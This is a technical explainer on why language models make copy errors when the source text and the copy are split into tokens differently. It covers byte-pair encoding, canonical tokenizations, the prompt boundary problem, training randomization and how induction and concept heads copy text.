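# Copy errors at token boundaries: when a language model must reproduce text that is split into tokens differently

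## How text becomes tokens, and why identical strings can differ

A language model continues text one *token* at a time. A token is a chunk of text, from a single byte to a word or more, that the model handles as a single symbol. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, a sampling rule picks one, and the process repeats with that token appended.

People often use language models to copy text exactly, such as a surname from a letter, a variable name from ten lines up or a clause from a contract. The *source span* is the text the model has to reproduce, and the *copy* is the model's reproduction. Every character in the copy should match, but the model outputs tokens, and the same characters can be one token sequence in the source span and a different one in the copy, a mismatch that causes copy errors of its own.

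A separate program, the tokenizer, has a *vocabulary*, a fixed list of tokens with a number for each. It encodes a string as a sequence of these numbers and decodes the numbers back into a string. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (Berglund and van der Merwe, 2023, *Formalizing BPE Tokenization*). OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* splits "tiktoken is great!" into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". The tokens for "is" and "great" include the space before the word.

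The model uses each token's number to look up a vector, a list of real numbers (Meister, 2026, *TokEval*), and never receives the letters themselves. Two tokens that differ only by a leading space are as separate in the vocabulary as any other two, so the model has to learn any relationship between them from training. A vocabulary of single characters or bytes would remove most of this problem, but it would make sequences much longer, which Meister notes requires more computation in both training and use.

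### Byte-pair encoding, worked by hand

The usual way to build a vocabulary is *byte-pair encoding*, or BPE. *LLBPE* (2026), a paper on faster tokenization, calls it the most widely used method in modern language models. BPE began in 1994 as a compression technique. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it for translation systems in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. At the time, these systems worked from fixed lists of 30,000 to 50,000 words and had no entry for a new name or compound.

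The procedure starts from single characters (or bytes, in most current versions). It counts how often each pair of adjacent tokens occurs in a training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats. The final vocabulary is the starting set plus one token for each merge.

In a small invented example, the training text contains "␣ban" five times (␣ stands for a space), "ban" without a space twice, and "␣fan" three times. The most common pair is a, n, which occurs ten times, so the first merge is a+n. The most common pair is then b, an, with seven occurrences, so the second merge is b+an. After that, ␣, ban occurs five times and no other pair occurs more than three times, so the third merge is ␣+ban. If merging stops there, the vocabulary holds every single character plus the three longer tokens "an", "ban" and "␣ban".

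To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into single characters and applies the merges in the order in which it learned them:

| Text | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ␣ban | (␣, b, a, n) → (␣, b, an) → (␣, ban) → (␣ban) | one token |
| ban | (b, a, n) → (b, an) → (ban) | one token, a different one |
| Ban | (B, a, n) → (B, an) | two tokens |
| ␣ba | (␣, b, a) | three tokens |

This looks erratic to anyone who thinks in words. "␣ban" and "ban" are each a single token, but they have different numbers and different vectors. "Ban" splits into two tokens because no merge involves a capital B. "␣ba" is shorter than "␣ban" but needs three tokens, because the first merge in the chain requires an n.

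In byte-pair encoding, the order of the merges, not the length of the tokens, determines how a string is split. In *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the example of GPT-2's tokenizer, which encodes "Thing" as "T" and "hing" although its vocabulary also contains "Th" and "ing". This makes it hard to guess by eye where the boundaries in a word fall. WordPiece, the method used by the BERT family of models, instead goes from left to right and takes the longest token that fits.

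### Pretokenization

Before any merging, real tokenizers use a text pattern to divide the string into chunks, or pretokens, a step called *pretokenization*. The merges then run inside each chunk separately, so ordinary tokens never span two chunks. In English text, the usual patterns cut before each space, and the space goes with the word that follows it. *Faster Superword Tokenization* (2026) explains that, as a result, a space can only be the first character of a word or part of a run of whitespace. That is why the invented vocabulary has "␣ban" and could not have "ban␣".

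Patterns differ in what else they split. According to Meister, GPT-4o's pattern also splits camelCase names at the inner capital and divides long numbers into groups of three digits, counting from the left.

Splitting text at spaces does not always keep tokens within words. Berglund and van der Merwe point out that Thai, Chinese and Japanese do not put spaces between words, and that programmers often strip optional whitespace from code to save bytes. In such text, a token can easily cross what a reader would call a word boundary. Some newer tokenizers are designed to allow this. For example, the "superword" designs in *Faster Superword Tokenization* allow a single token for "␣of␣the".

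### Canonical and non-canonical tokenizations

Decoding accepts far more than encoding produces. To decode a token sequence, the tokenizer just strings the pieces together, and with the invented vocabulary four different sequences give "␣ban":

- (␣ban)
- (␣, ban)
- (␣, b, an)
- (␣, b, a, n)

The encoder only ever outputs the first. That one is the *canonical tokenization* of the string, and the other three are *non-canonical tokenizations*. Vieira and colleagues state the general test as a round trip. A token sequence T is canonical exactly when

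encode(decode(T)) = T.

Decoding tokens into a string and encoding that string again does not always return the original tokens. For example, the two tokens (␣, ban) decode to "␣ban", which encodes to the single token (␣ban). Encoding a string and then decoding it always returns the original string, at least for tokenizers that do not normalize characters first.

Small pieces are not in themselves a sign of a non-canonical sequence. (B, an) is canonical and (b, an) is not.

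A string of n characters can be cut in n − 1 places, so it has up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ segmentations, depending on which pieces the vocabulary contains, but only one is canonical. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) note the same exponential growth in *Broken Tokens?*, and Vieira and colleagues count hundreds of segmentations for a string as short as "Hello, world".

### Encoding in pieces

A program that encodes "␣ba" and "n" separately and then joins the results gets the tokens (␣, b, a, n), whereas encoding the joined string gives the single token (␣ban). Joining two canonical token sequences can therefore produce one that is not canonical.

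Some cuts leave the tokens unchanged. Encoding "ban" and "␣ban" separately gives (ban, ␣ban), the same as encoding "ban␣ban" whole. Even the cut after "␣ba" is harmless if the next letter is d, because "␣bad" encodes to (␣, b, a, d) with or without the cut. Whether a cut changes the tokens therefore depends on the text after it.

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, prove that with BPE, encoding two strings separately gives the same tokens as encoding them together if and only if no merge crosses the join when the tokenizer processes the whole string. They also give a local version, which they credit to van Antwerpen and Neubeck. A sequence is canonical if and only if every pair of adjacent tokens in it is canonical. In (␣, b, a, n), the pair a, n is not canonical. Adding more tokens cannot make the sequence canonical, because that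 pair stays in it.

Berglund and van der Merwe show that if a text is cut between two of its canonical tokens, each part encodes on its own just as it did in the whole text. They also show that joining parts of different tokenized texts can give a sequence the tokenizer would not produce. With only the merges a+a and b+b, "ab" encodes to (a, b) and "ba" to (b, a), but joining the first token of "ab" to the second token of "ba" gives "aa", which the tokenizer encodes as a single token.

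The reasoning so far covers only merges, and pretokenization can break it. Hayase and colleagues give an example from the tokenizer of OLMo 2, an open model. Two spaces on their own encode to one two-space token, but two spaces followed by the digit 0 encode to three tokens (␣, ␣, 0), because the pretokenization pattern splits the last space off from a run when other text follows. The sequence (␣, ␣) is therefore non-canonical on its own but canonical before a 0. A prompt that ends after those two spaces stops at a token boundary of the full text, yet its spaces encode differently than they do in the full text. The simple rule is a good guide for letters in ordinary English prose but needs checking around whitespace.

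### Two ways in which a copy can differ from its source

The first is a change of surroundings or casing. Suppose the word to be copied is "ban" in "the␣ban", where it is the token "␣ban". If the copy comes right after an opening quotation mark, the canonical token is "ban". If the copy opens a sentence, the word becomes "Ban", which is tokenized as (B, an) and shares no token with the source. (Strictly, "Ban" is a different string, because one character has changed.) In each case the source and the copy are both canonical, since each is what the tokenizer would produce for that text in that place.

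Real vocabularies behave the same way. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* lists spelling, capitalization and surrounding text as the factors that can change how a word divides. An earlier help page, OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?*, gives example token numbers: 2266 for "␣red", 7738 for "Red" at the start of a sentence, and a third number for "␣Red". The same digits can also divide differently without any change in spacing or case. If digits are grouped in threes from the left, "12345" divides into 123 and 45, but its last four digits, written alone as "2345", divide into 234 and 5.

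The second way is a forced cut. Hayase and colleagues describe the standard procedure, in which software encodes the prompt, the model samples further tokens, and the software decodes them. No token can span the end of the prompt. Suppose again that the source contains "␣ban", and that the prompt ends partway through the copy, at "␣ba". The model receives (␣, b, a), which is canonical for the text so far. The next character should be n, and the only token in the invented vocabulary that begins with n is "n" itself, so every output that completes the word correctly is non-canonical. The token "n" never directly follows the token "a" in a canonical tokenization, because the first merge always joins them. Training on the tokenizer's output therefore includes no example of the step needed to complete the copy.

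OLMo 2's tokenizer encodes "Hello␣world" as (Hello, ␣world) and "Hello␣wor" as (Hello, ␣wor). Hayase and colleagues show that the tokenizer never outputs the token "ld" after "␣wor". The resulting distortion of the model's predictions is called the prompt boundary problem.

To tell the two cases apart, the round-trip test joins the prompt and the correct copy into one token sequence, decodes it to text and encodes that text again. The result matches the original sequence if only the surrounding text changed, but differs if there was a harmful forced cut.

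They can also occur together. If the prompt ends with a space just before the word to copy, the model has to output "ban" where the source has "␣ban", and the joined sequence (␣, ban) is also non-canonical. This is the reason for the common advice not to end a prompt with a space.

### What an exact copy requires

If s is the text still missing from the copy when the prompt ends, the model has to output a sequence of tokens C such that decode(C) = s, and then stop or go on to other text. Any C that decodes to s is correct, so an exact copy can share no tokens with its source. A program that compared token IDs would wrongly mark such a copy as a failure.

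What a model must do to copy text depends on where the token boundaries fall. When the copy has the same canonical tokens as the source, the model can repeat them one by one without knowing how they are spelled. Induction heads suit this kind of repetition. They are parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it a more likely prediction.

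When a model has to copy "␣ban" as "ban", repeating the source token gives the wrong result. The model must have learned that the two tokens are related, because nothing in their vocabulary entries shows this. Copying "␣ban" as (B, an) also requires turning one token into two and capitalizing the first. If the prompt ends in "␣ba", the model has to determine which letters of "␣ban" are still missing, even though the source contains the word as a single token.

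The same difficulty can arise at the end of a span. To copy only "ba" from "␣ban", the model has to output "b" and then "a", neither of which is a token in the source, and stop before the "n".

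## How rarely models meet other segmentations in training

With the invented vocabulary, finishing "␣ban" from "␣ba" requires a step from "a" to "n" that never occurs in training, and Vieira and colleagues note that a larger corpus would not help. Zheng and colleagues point out that BPE tokenizers are deterministic, so a word between spaces always gets the same token or tokens. Even if "␣ban" occurred a million times in the training data, it would be segmented the same way every time.

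The guarantee holds for each chunk in its context, but the same letters can be tokenized differently elsewhere. Training text contains many instances of "ban", "␣ban" and "Ban". The German word "Eigelb" (egg yolk) joins "Ei" and "gelb", but a tokenizer can split it as (␣E, igel, b), so the letters of "gelb" do not always become the same tokens. Pretokenization patterns cause further variation. Vieira and colleagues show that GPT-2's tokenizer encodes two line breaks as one token at the end of a text, but as two tokens when a word follows. It normally makes the possessive 's a separate chunk, but after "Inc." it groups the full stop with the apostrophe and puts the "s" in its own chunk.

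Training contains a fair amount of indirect evidence about which tokens share letters, but it lacks examples of the same chunk split into different tokens in the same place.

### The information in an absent token

Suppose a training text contains "␣ban" 90 times, "␣bad" 10 times and no other word that starts with "ba". The letter n follows "␣ba" 90% of the time. But "␣ban" is always a single token, so the token sequence (␣, b, a) occurs only in the ten cases of "␣bad", where the next token is always d. A model that fits this data perfectly gives n a probability of zero after (␣, b, a).

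That prediction is correct for the training data. The tokenizer would have merged "a" with "n" if "n" had come next, so a boundary after "a" means that the next letter is not "n". When a prompt stops at "␣ba", the boundary exists only because the prompt ended, but the model receives the same tokens and cannot distinguish the two cases.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, cut the phrase "natural language processing" before its last letter, so that it ended in the tokens (␣process, in). Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, then gave "g" a probability of only 0.002. Over the whole phrase, the canonical token sequence had a probability of 4.77 × 10⁻⁸, about 30 million times that of the sequence with the cut (1.58 × 10⁻¹⁵), though both spell the same text.

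Hayase and colleagues found the same pattern in OLMo 2 1B. After "Hello␣wor", the token "ld" had a probability of about 0.0005. After "Hello" alone, "␣world" had a probability of 0.03, so removing three correct letters from the prompt made the intended word about 60 times more likely. When they always took the most probable next token after "Hello␣wor", the model produced the correct next letter, "l", but then a comma instead of "d".

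The probabilities in these examples are measurements, but the claim that the model has learned to treat the boundary as evidence is an inference. It follows closely from how the training data is made, and both groups give this explanation.

### How much probability non-canonical sequences receive

Real models do not reach zero. The last step of the computation, called softmax, turns scores into probabilities and gives every token in the vocabulary at least a little. The full probability of a string S is therefore a sum over all token sequences T that decode to it:

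P(S) = Σ P(T), over all T with decode(T) = S.

Researchers call this sum the marginal probability. Most people compute only the term for the canonical tokenization, and several papers have examined how much probability that leaves out.

According to Hayase and colleagues, *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (2023) found that non-canonical tokenizations have a negligible share of a string's probability, while later work concluded the opposite. They list *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) among the later work, but its conclusion is milder. It reports that the canonical tokenization is in practice the most likely one and has nearly all of the string's probability, but that the small remainder still carries useful signal. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) reports that much of this remainder belongs to sequences that are almost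 canonical, for example with one token split in two.

Hayase and colleagues also measured the effect directly. At each position in a set of texts, they removed every next token that would make the sequence non-canonical, rescaled the remaining probabilities, and checked how much better the model predicted the text. The loss fell by only 0.00029 nats per byte for OLMo 2 1B, from about 1.06, and by 0.00021 for the 7B model, from about 0.79. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) Assuming around four bytes per token, the models gave roughly 0.1% of the probability at each step to non-canonical tokens.

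Vieira and colleagues instead measured the canonicality rate Z, the probability that a model's entire output is canonical. Discarding all non-canonical samples and rescaling the probabilities of the rest makes every canonical text 1/Z times as probable, which lowers the loss by −log₂ Z bits per text. They estimated Z from 2,000 samples per model. The rates below follow from the losses they report on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text.

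| Model | Reduction in loss (bits per text) | Implied share of samples that are fully canonical |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.9 | 27% |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.0 | 25% |
| GPT-2 large | 1.2 | 44% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.5 | 35% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.8 | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 38% |

Sample length explains most of the difference between one group finding almost no non-canonical steps and the other finding that, for most of these models, more than half of all samples contain one. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being non-canonical, only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of 1,000-token texts contain no non-canonical step. The GPT-2 models tend to produce long, rambling texts, so Vieira and colleagues capped their samples at 1,024 tokens. The share of samples without a non-canonical step was still falling at that length, whereas for the Llama models it levelled off after 256 tokens.

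Individual passages can depart from these averages. Vieira and colleagues found a passage from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles with unusual spacing around punctuation, where GPT-2 gave the canonical tokenization only 2.7% of the string's probability and ranked it fourth. Most of the alternatives differed in how they split line breaks and symbols. The effect also seems to fade when a model trains on that style of text. Before further training, blocking non-canonical tokens improved GPT-2 small by 2.2 bits per text on WikiText. After three passes over a WikiText sample, versions trained with and without the block had the same loss.

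A small non-canonical share is a problem for copying at a forced cut. Nearly all the positions behind these averages have a canonical next token available, and the model should choose it. After "␣ba", however, no canonical token leads to "␣ban", so the model can copy correctly only by choosing a non-canonical token, whose probability training pushed towards zero. The averages do not show how large that probability is at a cut. Measuring it requires an experiment with cut prompts.

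### How often models output them

Vieira and colleagues listed the non-canonical pairs of tokens that each model produced most often. Many are common words split in the wrong place, such as (␣normal, ized), (h, ands), (␣Gen, ocide) and (␣Congress, man). They found no clear pattern in which words a model gets wrong, and no pair dominates. The most frequent pair for any of the six models is two wide spaces, as used in Chinese and Japanese typesetting, which Llama 3.1 8B produces about once per hundred samples. Some of the whitespace pairs may be false positives, because their test covers only the merges, with a list of manual corrections for pretokenization, and pretokenization most often changes the result for whitespace.

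Commercial chat models also produce non-canonical tokenizations. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* because providers charge per token, so two customers can pay different prices for identical text. They built 100 prompts for each of three tasks (translating, spell-checking and rephrasing short Wikipedia texts) and ran each prompt 100 times, changing only the random seed. They looked for pairs of outputs with the same characters but different numbers of tokens. At least one output in any such pair must be non-canonical.

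In one pair, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, produced the same German translation of a sentence twice, once in 26 tokens and once in 28. The two outputs split the words "südöstlichen" and "Brasilien" differently. Across the German tests, the open Llama and Qwen models regularly produced such pairs in all three tasks, and the GPT and Claude models did so in at least one task. The Gemini model never did, although fewer than 1% of its outputs were non-canonical. Mismatches were more common in other languages than in German. For Turkish and Swahili, at least 7% of prompts led an OpenAI model labelled gpt5m to give identical texts of different token lengths. That figure counts prompts with at least one mismatch among 100 runs, so it is a poor guide to how often a single output is affected. The method also misses any pair whose segmentations differ but have the same number of tokens.

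They found that in longer translations into German, once the model had written a word with non-canonical tokens, it usually wrote the word the same way when it came up again. The model seems to repeat the tokens it has already used, even when the tokenizer would never have produced them. This suggests that copying can override the preference for canonical tokens if the non-canonical tokens are already in the context. When a prompt cuts a word for the first time, the context has no earlier example to copy.

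### Where other segmentations could enter training

The claim that training data contains only canonical sequences assumes that the software encodes each document whole and does not change the tokens afterward. Several common practices violate this assumption. How much they affect copying is inferred from how tokenizers work rather than measured.

Training software cuts long documents to fit windows of fixed length. If it encodes the text before cutting, every piece stays canonical apart from occasional whitespace effects. If a character limit in a web scraper, for example, cuts the text before encoding, a document can end in "␣ba" and become (␣, b, a). The model then learns that a text can stop there, but it still gets no example of "n" after "a", because the rest of the word is missing or in a different document.

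Many models also get fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches them to fill gaps in a text, a skill code editors need. The training software divides a document into a beginning, a middle and an end, puts the middle last, and separates the parts with marker tokens. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used this method when pretraining its V3 model, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). If the software splits the document at random characters and encodes the parts separately, many of the cuts fall inside tokens. For example, the beginning might end in "␣ba" and the middle start with "n".

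This is probably the closest that ordinary training comes to the forced cut, but the layout matters. If a marker separates "␣ba" from "n", the model learns to finish a broken word after that marker, and the skill may not carry over to a prompt without one. A format that places the middle directly after the beginning does show the model (␣, b, a, n). Neither format helps if the software divides the text only between tokens.

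In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model writes outputs, a program or another model scores them, and the training makes the tokens of high-scoring outputs more likely. If the software passes along the sampled tokens unchanged, it keeps any non-canonical sequence the model wrote, so a correct answer that contains (␣normal, ized) makes that split more likely in future. If the software decodes the output to text and encodes it again, it removes the split.

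At the rate of 0.1% per token estimated above, a million sampled tokens would include about a thousand non-canonical steps. These would mostly be splits the model already tends to produce, so there is little reason to expect them to cover the arbitrary places where a user might stop typing.

### Randomizing the segmentation on purpose

Some training methods deliberately vary the segmentation. At each step of encoding in *BPE-Dropout* (2019), the tokenizer drops each applicable merge with probability p, usually 0.1, then applies the earliest-learned merge that remains. It stops when none remain. At p = 0 this is ordinary BPE, and at p = 1 every word is split into characters. Merges are dropped only during training, so the finished model receives canonical tokens.

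For "␣ban" in the invented vocabulary, only one merge is possible at each step, so the probabilities are easy to work out:

| Result | How it arises | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| (␣, b, a, n) | first merge dropped | 0.1 |
| (␣, b, an) | second merge dropped | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| (␣, ban) | third merge dropped | 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.081 |
| (␣ban) | nothing dropped | 0.9³ = 0.729 |

The training data now includes the step from "a" to "n". Of 90 cases of "␣ban", about nine are split into single characters, as are all 10 cases of "␣bad", since no merge applies to them. After (␣, b, a), the next token is n in 9 of 19 cases, or 47%. That is far better than zero but well below the 90% that the letters alone would give. The example agrees with Lundberg's remark, which Hayase and colleagues cite, that random tokenization may make the prompt boundary problem less severe but cannot remove it.

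*StochasTok* (2025) repeatedly splits random tokens into smaller ones from the vocabulary after the text has been tokenized, so one word appears in many forms. It doesn't use the tokenizer's merges, so it works with any tokenizer. Developers can use it throughout pretraining and switch it off for later fine-tuning, or apply it to an existing model. The paper reports large gains on language games that test a model on how words are built from smaller parts. This skill should help a model work out which letters of a word are still missing, but finishing a copy from a cut prompt is a different task.

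Splitting tokens further also cannot produce every segmentation. GPT-2's tokenizer encodes "Thing" as (T, hing), while a prompt that stops after "Th" gives the single token (Th), so the model needs the sequence (Th, ing) to finish the word. Splitting (T, hing) can give (T, h, ing), but it cannot join T and h to make (Th, ing). BPE-dropout can produce (Th, ing) because skipping one merge can allow a different one.

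DeepSeek used randomization much more narrowly. The tokenizer of DeepSeek-V3 has tokens that combine punctuation with a line break, so a colon at the end of a line can form one token with the break. A prompt that ends with the colon but not the break then stops partway through that token. The developers were concerned about this in multi-line prompts, especially the few-shot prompts common in evaluations, which contain several worked examples before the question. During training, they randomly split some of the combined tokens. This splitting did not apply to words or identifiers. The DeepSeek-V3 report gives neither the proportion of tokens split nor a comparison with a model trained without the splitting, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

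### What randomization costs

Any method that breaks tokens up makes sequences longer, so processing the same amount of text takes more computation. With BPE-dropout at p = 0.1, for example, "␣ban" takes 1.56 tokens on average instead of one, though the average would be different with a real vocabulary.

Randomization also spreads a text's probability across different segmentations. A model that fits the randomized data would write "␣ban" as a single token only 73% of the time. In a text of ten such words, the canonical sequence would hold 0.729¹⁰, or about 4%, of the text's probability. The usual shortcut of scoring a text by its canonical tokens alone would then badly underestimate its probability. Outputs would also become longer and, under per-token pricing, more expensive. Even in models whose output is mostly canonical, Chatzi and colleagues found that outputs with the same text differed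 in token count by up to 15%. Turning the randomization off for the last part of training, as *StochasTok* allows, should pull the model back towards canonical output, though the model may forget some of what it learned about other segmentations.

Randomization also interferes with one of the better fixes. Hayase and colleagues correct for the prompt boundary at inference by considering only canonical sequences, and they state that their analysis depends on a deterministic tokenizer. For a model trained with BPE-dropout, the sequences they exclude would have a substantial share of the probability. A developer who can change how the model generates text therefore has little reason to accept these drawbacks just to improve copying. Randomization is easier to justify for a model that others will run with ordinary software, and in that case splitting only one troublesome class of tokens, as DeepSeek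 did, limits the drawbacks.

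## How attention heads copy, and what they match on

When a prompt stops at "␣ba", training lowers the probability of the "n" that would finish the word. But a model that is copying also has the complete word in its context, in the source span. How much that helps depends on how the model finds the right place in the source and what it copies from there.

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token in the context and updates these vectors layer by layer. Each layer has several *attention heads*, which move information between positions, and usually an MLP, a small network that works on each position separately. The final vector at the last position determines the probabilities for the next token.

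From the vector at each position i, an attention head computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It compares the query with the keys at the same and all earlier positions j:

Aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ), outputᵢ = W Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ.

The weights Aᵢⱼ add up to one and are called the head's attention, and W is a learned matrix. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) emphasized that a head has two separable parts. Queries and keys determine where information comes from, while the values and W determine what effect it has, so copying can fail in either part.

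### The steps of an induction head

Elhage and colleagues studied toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, which are simple enough to analyze by hand. In the two-layer models they found induction heads, each of which depends on a head in the first layer.

Suppose the source is "the␣ban␣fan", which the invented vocabulary splits into (t, h, e, ␣ban, ␣, f, an), and the model has copied "the" so far.

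1. In the first layer, a *previous-token head* attends one position back from every token and adds information about what it finds there. The vector at "␣ban" now includes the information that "e" came before it.
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes its keys from this added information and its query from the current token. The query at the copy's "e" matches the key at "␣ban".
3. The head attends to "␣ban" and raises the probability of that token coming next.

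If tᵢ is the token at position i, the head attends from i to any earlier position j where tⱼ₋₁ = tᵢ, and promotes tⱼ as the next token. Elhage and colleagues tested this on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary text statistics could not help, and the heads still attended to the right positions. When the current token had not occurred before, the heads attended to the start of the context and had little effect.

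Matching on a single common token like "e" would produce many false matches. The forum post *Some common confusion about induction heads* points out that this two-head design is only the minimal version, and that a head can match a longer run of tokens by using information from further back. Larger models have many such heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports 13 to 15 in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters, compared with four in models with a dedicated copying component.

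### The same steps when the tokens differ

The source stays the same in the cases below, and only the copy changes.

| Copy so far | Last token | Needed next | What an exact match finds in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | e | ␣ban | "e" before "␣ban", so the head promotes the right token |
| the␣ | ␣ | ban | "␣" before "f", so the head promotes "f" |
| the␣ba | a | n | nothing |
| B (the start of "Ban") | B | an | nothing |
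| "ban (after a quotation mark) | ban | ␣ | nothing, because the source has "␣ban" |

The first step works in every row because the previous-token head has already labelled the source correctly. The second step fails because no key in the source carries the token "a". The source contains that letter only inside larger tokens.

A false match can be worse than none. In the second row, the head pushes the copy towards "the␣fan". The same can happen at a forced cut if the prompt also contains "␣bad", which is (␣, b, a, d). The query for "a" then matches there, and the head promotes "d", the letter that training already makes likely after (␣, b, a).

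A head that matches longer runs of tokens does not solve this. The "e" appears in both the source and the copy, but it is one token before "␣ban" in the source and four tokens before the next token in the copy. A head that relies on fixed distances would have to account for this difference.

Even if another head did attend from "the␣ba" to "␣ban", the third step would produce the wrong text, because promoting the attended token would give "the␣ba␣ban". The model needs only the "n", and an induction head has no step for removing the "␣ba" that is already there.

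Matching can probably tolerate more variation than copying. Elhage and colleagues describe the query as matching *similar* keys, and report that induction heads repeat sequences both exactly and approximately. The LessWrong post *how do induction heads actually work in transformers* hypothesizes that a model can store the matched token in a heavily compressed form, which even helps with fuzzy matching, but must fully specify the token it copies.

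A tolerant match would be enough in the last row of the table. If the vectors for "ban" and "␣ban" are similar, the head can find the right place, and the next token is "␣" in both source and copy. After that, the two sequences are identical again and ordinary induction can continue. On this account, a mismatch should cause many more errors around the first word of a copy, or wherever a cut falls, than further on.

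### How a toy model linked "R" to "␣Ralph"

Elhage and colleagues also found a way around the mismatch in one-layer models, which cannot form induction heads because they have no earlier head to build on. A head in such a model learns associations among an earlier token in the context, the current token and the next token. Most of the heads use much of their capacity for copying.

A tokenizer may have a single token for "␣Ralph" but split "Ralph" into (R, alph) when no space comes before it, for instance at the start of a paragraph or after an opening quotation mark. Some heads partly specialize in handling this split. From the current token "R", they attend to an earlier "␣Ralph" and promote "alph" as the next token.

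This handles mismatches that come from a change of surroundings. The canonical tokenization in those places is (R, alph), so training includes examples of the step from one tokenization to the other. The model still has to learn the association for each word, and when a prompt stops at an arbitrary letter of a name, training may never have included the resulting pair of pieces.

In these toy models, once a head attends to a token, its effect on the prediction depends on that token alone. Elhage and colleagues describe a head that promotes both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", and therefore also promotes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". By the same reasoning, a head that promotes "alph" whenever it attends to "␣Ralph" would also do so after "Ral", which gives "Ralalph". To supply "alph" after "R" and "ph" after "Ral", a model needs separate heads, or later layers that combine the source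 word with the part already written. Full-sized models have later layers, so this limit does not directly apply to them.

The heads' ordinary copying is also looser than the word suggests. Attending to a token raises the probability of that token most, and of similar tokens to a lesser extent. One test that Elhage and colleagues considered for a copying head asks whether a token is among the few whose probability it raises most, instead of requiring it to come first. They allowed this so that the same word with different capitalization or a space would not count against the head. They did not think any of their tests fully captured copying. (By the one they settled on, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads.)

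So a head that attends to "␣ban" may also raise the probability of "ban", and the rest of the model can choose whichever fits after a quotation mark. How often large models choose correctly has to be measured. This loose copying helps less with "Ban", because the invented vocabulary has no single token for the capitalized word whose probability the head could raise.

### Copying tokens and copying meanings

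These toy models date from 2021. In larger models, Feucht, Todd and colleagues found a second group of heads that copy whole words and names (*The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, 2025). The paper calls these *concept induction heads* and the kind described so far *token induction heads*.

To find heads that copy whole words, the researchers built prompts in which random tokens led up to a word or name of several tokens, such as "waxwing" (w, ax, wing), and the sequence then started again from the beginning. In a second version, the first half was unrelated, so there was nothing to copy. They inserted the output of a single head from the first run into the second, at the position just before "w". They then measured whether "ax" became more likely one step later. A head that raises the probability of the token after next has presumably carried over the whole word. To find token heads, they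 used random tokens throughout and measured the probability of the next one.

Token heads and concept heads overlap little and attend to different tokens. When Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta, is about to copy "windowpane" (window, p, ane), its token heads attend to "window", the next token to copy. Its concept heads attend to "ane", the last token of the word.

Feucht and colleagues then disabled each group by replacing the heads' outputs with their averages over unrelated text. The model had to continue a numbered list of ten words after seeing an earlier list. In Llama-2-7b the results were:

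| Task | Token heads disabled | Concept heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | fails | little change |
| Copy English words | little change | little change |
| Put English words in capitals | little change | little change |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | little change | accuracy drops |

The model can therefore copy familiar words by either route. But these scores are based on only the first token of each answer, so they do not measure whether the model copied every letter correctly.

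On longer texts, the second route preserved most of the meaning but not the wording, so it failed to produce exact copies. With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence that the intact model copied exactly. It changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines", dropped a phrase and rearranged others, although the sentence appeared twice in its prompt. Llama-3-8b replaced a Python loop with an equivalent one-line expression.

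The two groups of heads are less clearly separated in some cases. In Llama-3-8b, capitalization seemed to use both groups. In Pythia-6.9b, disabling the token heads also harmed translation. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for this, though they note that Pythia-6.9b had far less training than the other models.

They also repeated the Llama-2-7b experiment separately for words of one, two and three tokens. The pattern held at each length but was weakest for single-token words. Disabling the concept heads harmed the translation of single-token French words less, perhaps because a token head that moves one token then moves the whole word. The two routes were easier to distinguish for two- and three-token words.

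This breakdown varies how many tokens a word has, but in the copying tasks the source and the copy still had the same tokens. The capitalization task comes closer to a mismatch, because "live" and "LIVE" are different tokens and Feucht and colleagues left out pairs that shared a first token. Llama-2-7b could still do this task with either group of heads disabled, which is some evidence that both routes can handle a change between two canonical forms.

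### How several tokens become one word

The concept route needs a representation of the whole word. A word that spans several tokens has none at the start, so the model has to build one, a process researchers call *detokenization*.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested this by randomly splitting single-token words into two to five pieces, for example "cats" into (ca, ts). They gave Llama2-7B the pieces with the preceding 100 tokens of text, and checked at each layer whether the vector at the last piece was closest to the vocabulary entry for the intact word. The vector matched the intact word for more than 80% of words at layer 15, and for 93.2% in at least one of the 32 layers. For words with a typo, the match rate peaked at about 40% in the best layer.

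In the first two or three layers, the last piece of a word attends strongly to the pieces before it, but this attention then falls by up to 90%. MLPs in the following layers add the representation of the full word. When Kaplan and colleagues removed only the MLP updates that carried the intact word, which were in about 5% of layers, the share of words recovered from a split such as (eat, ing) fell from 85% to 18%. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found a similar first stage in the weights of GPT-2, where some first-layer heads link "iens" back to "sap".

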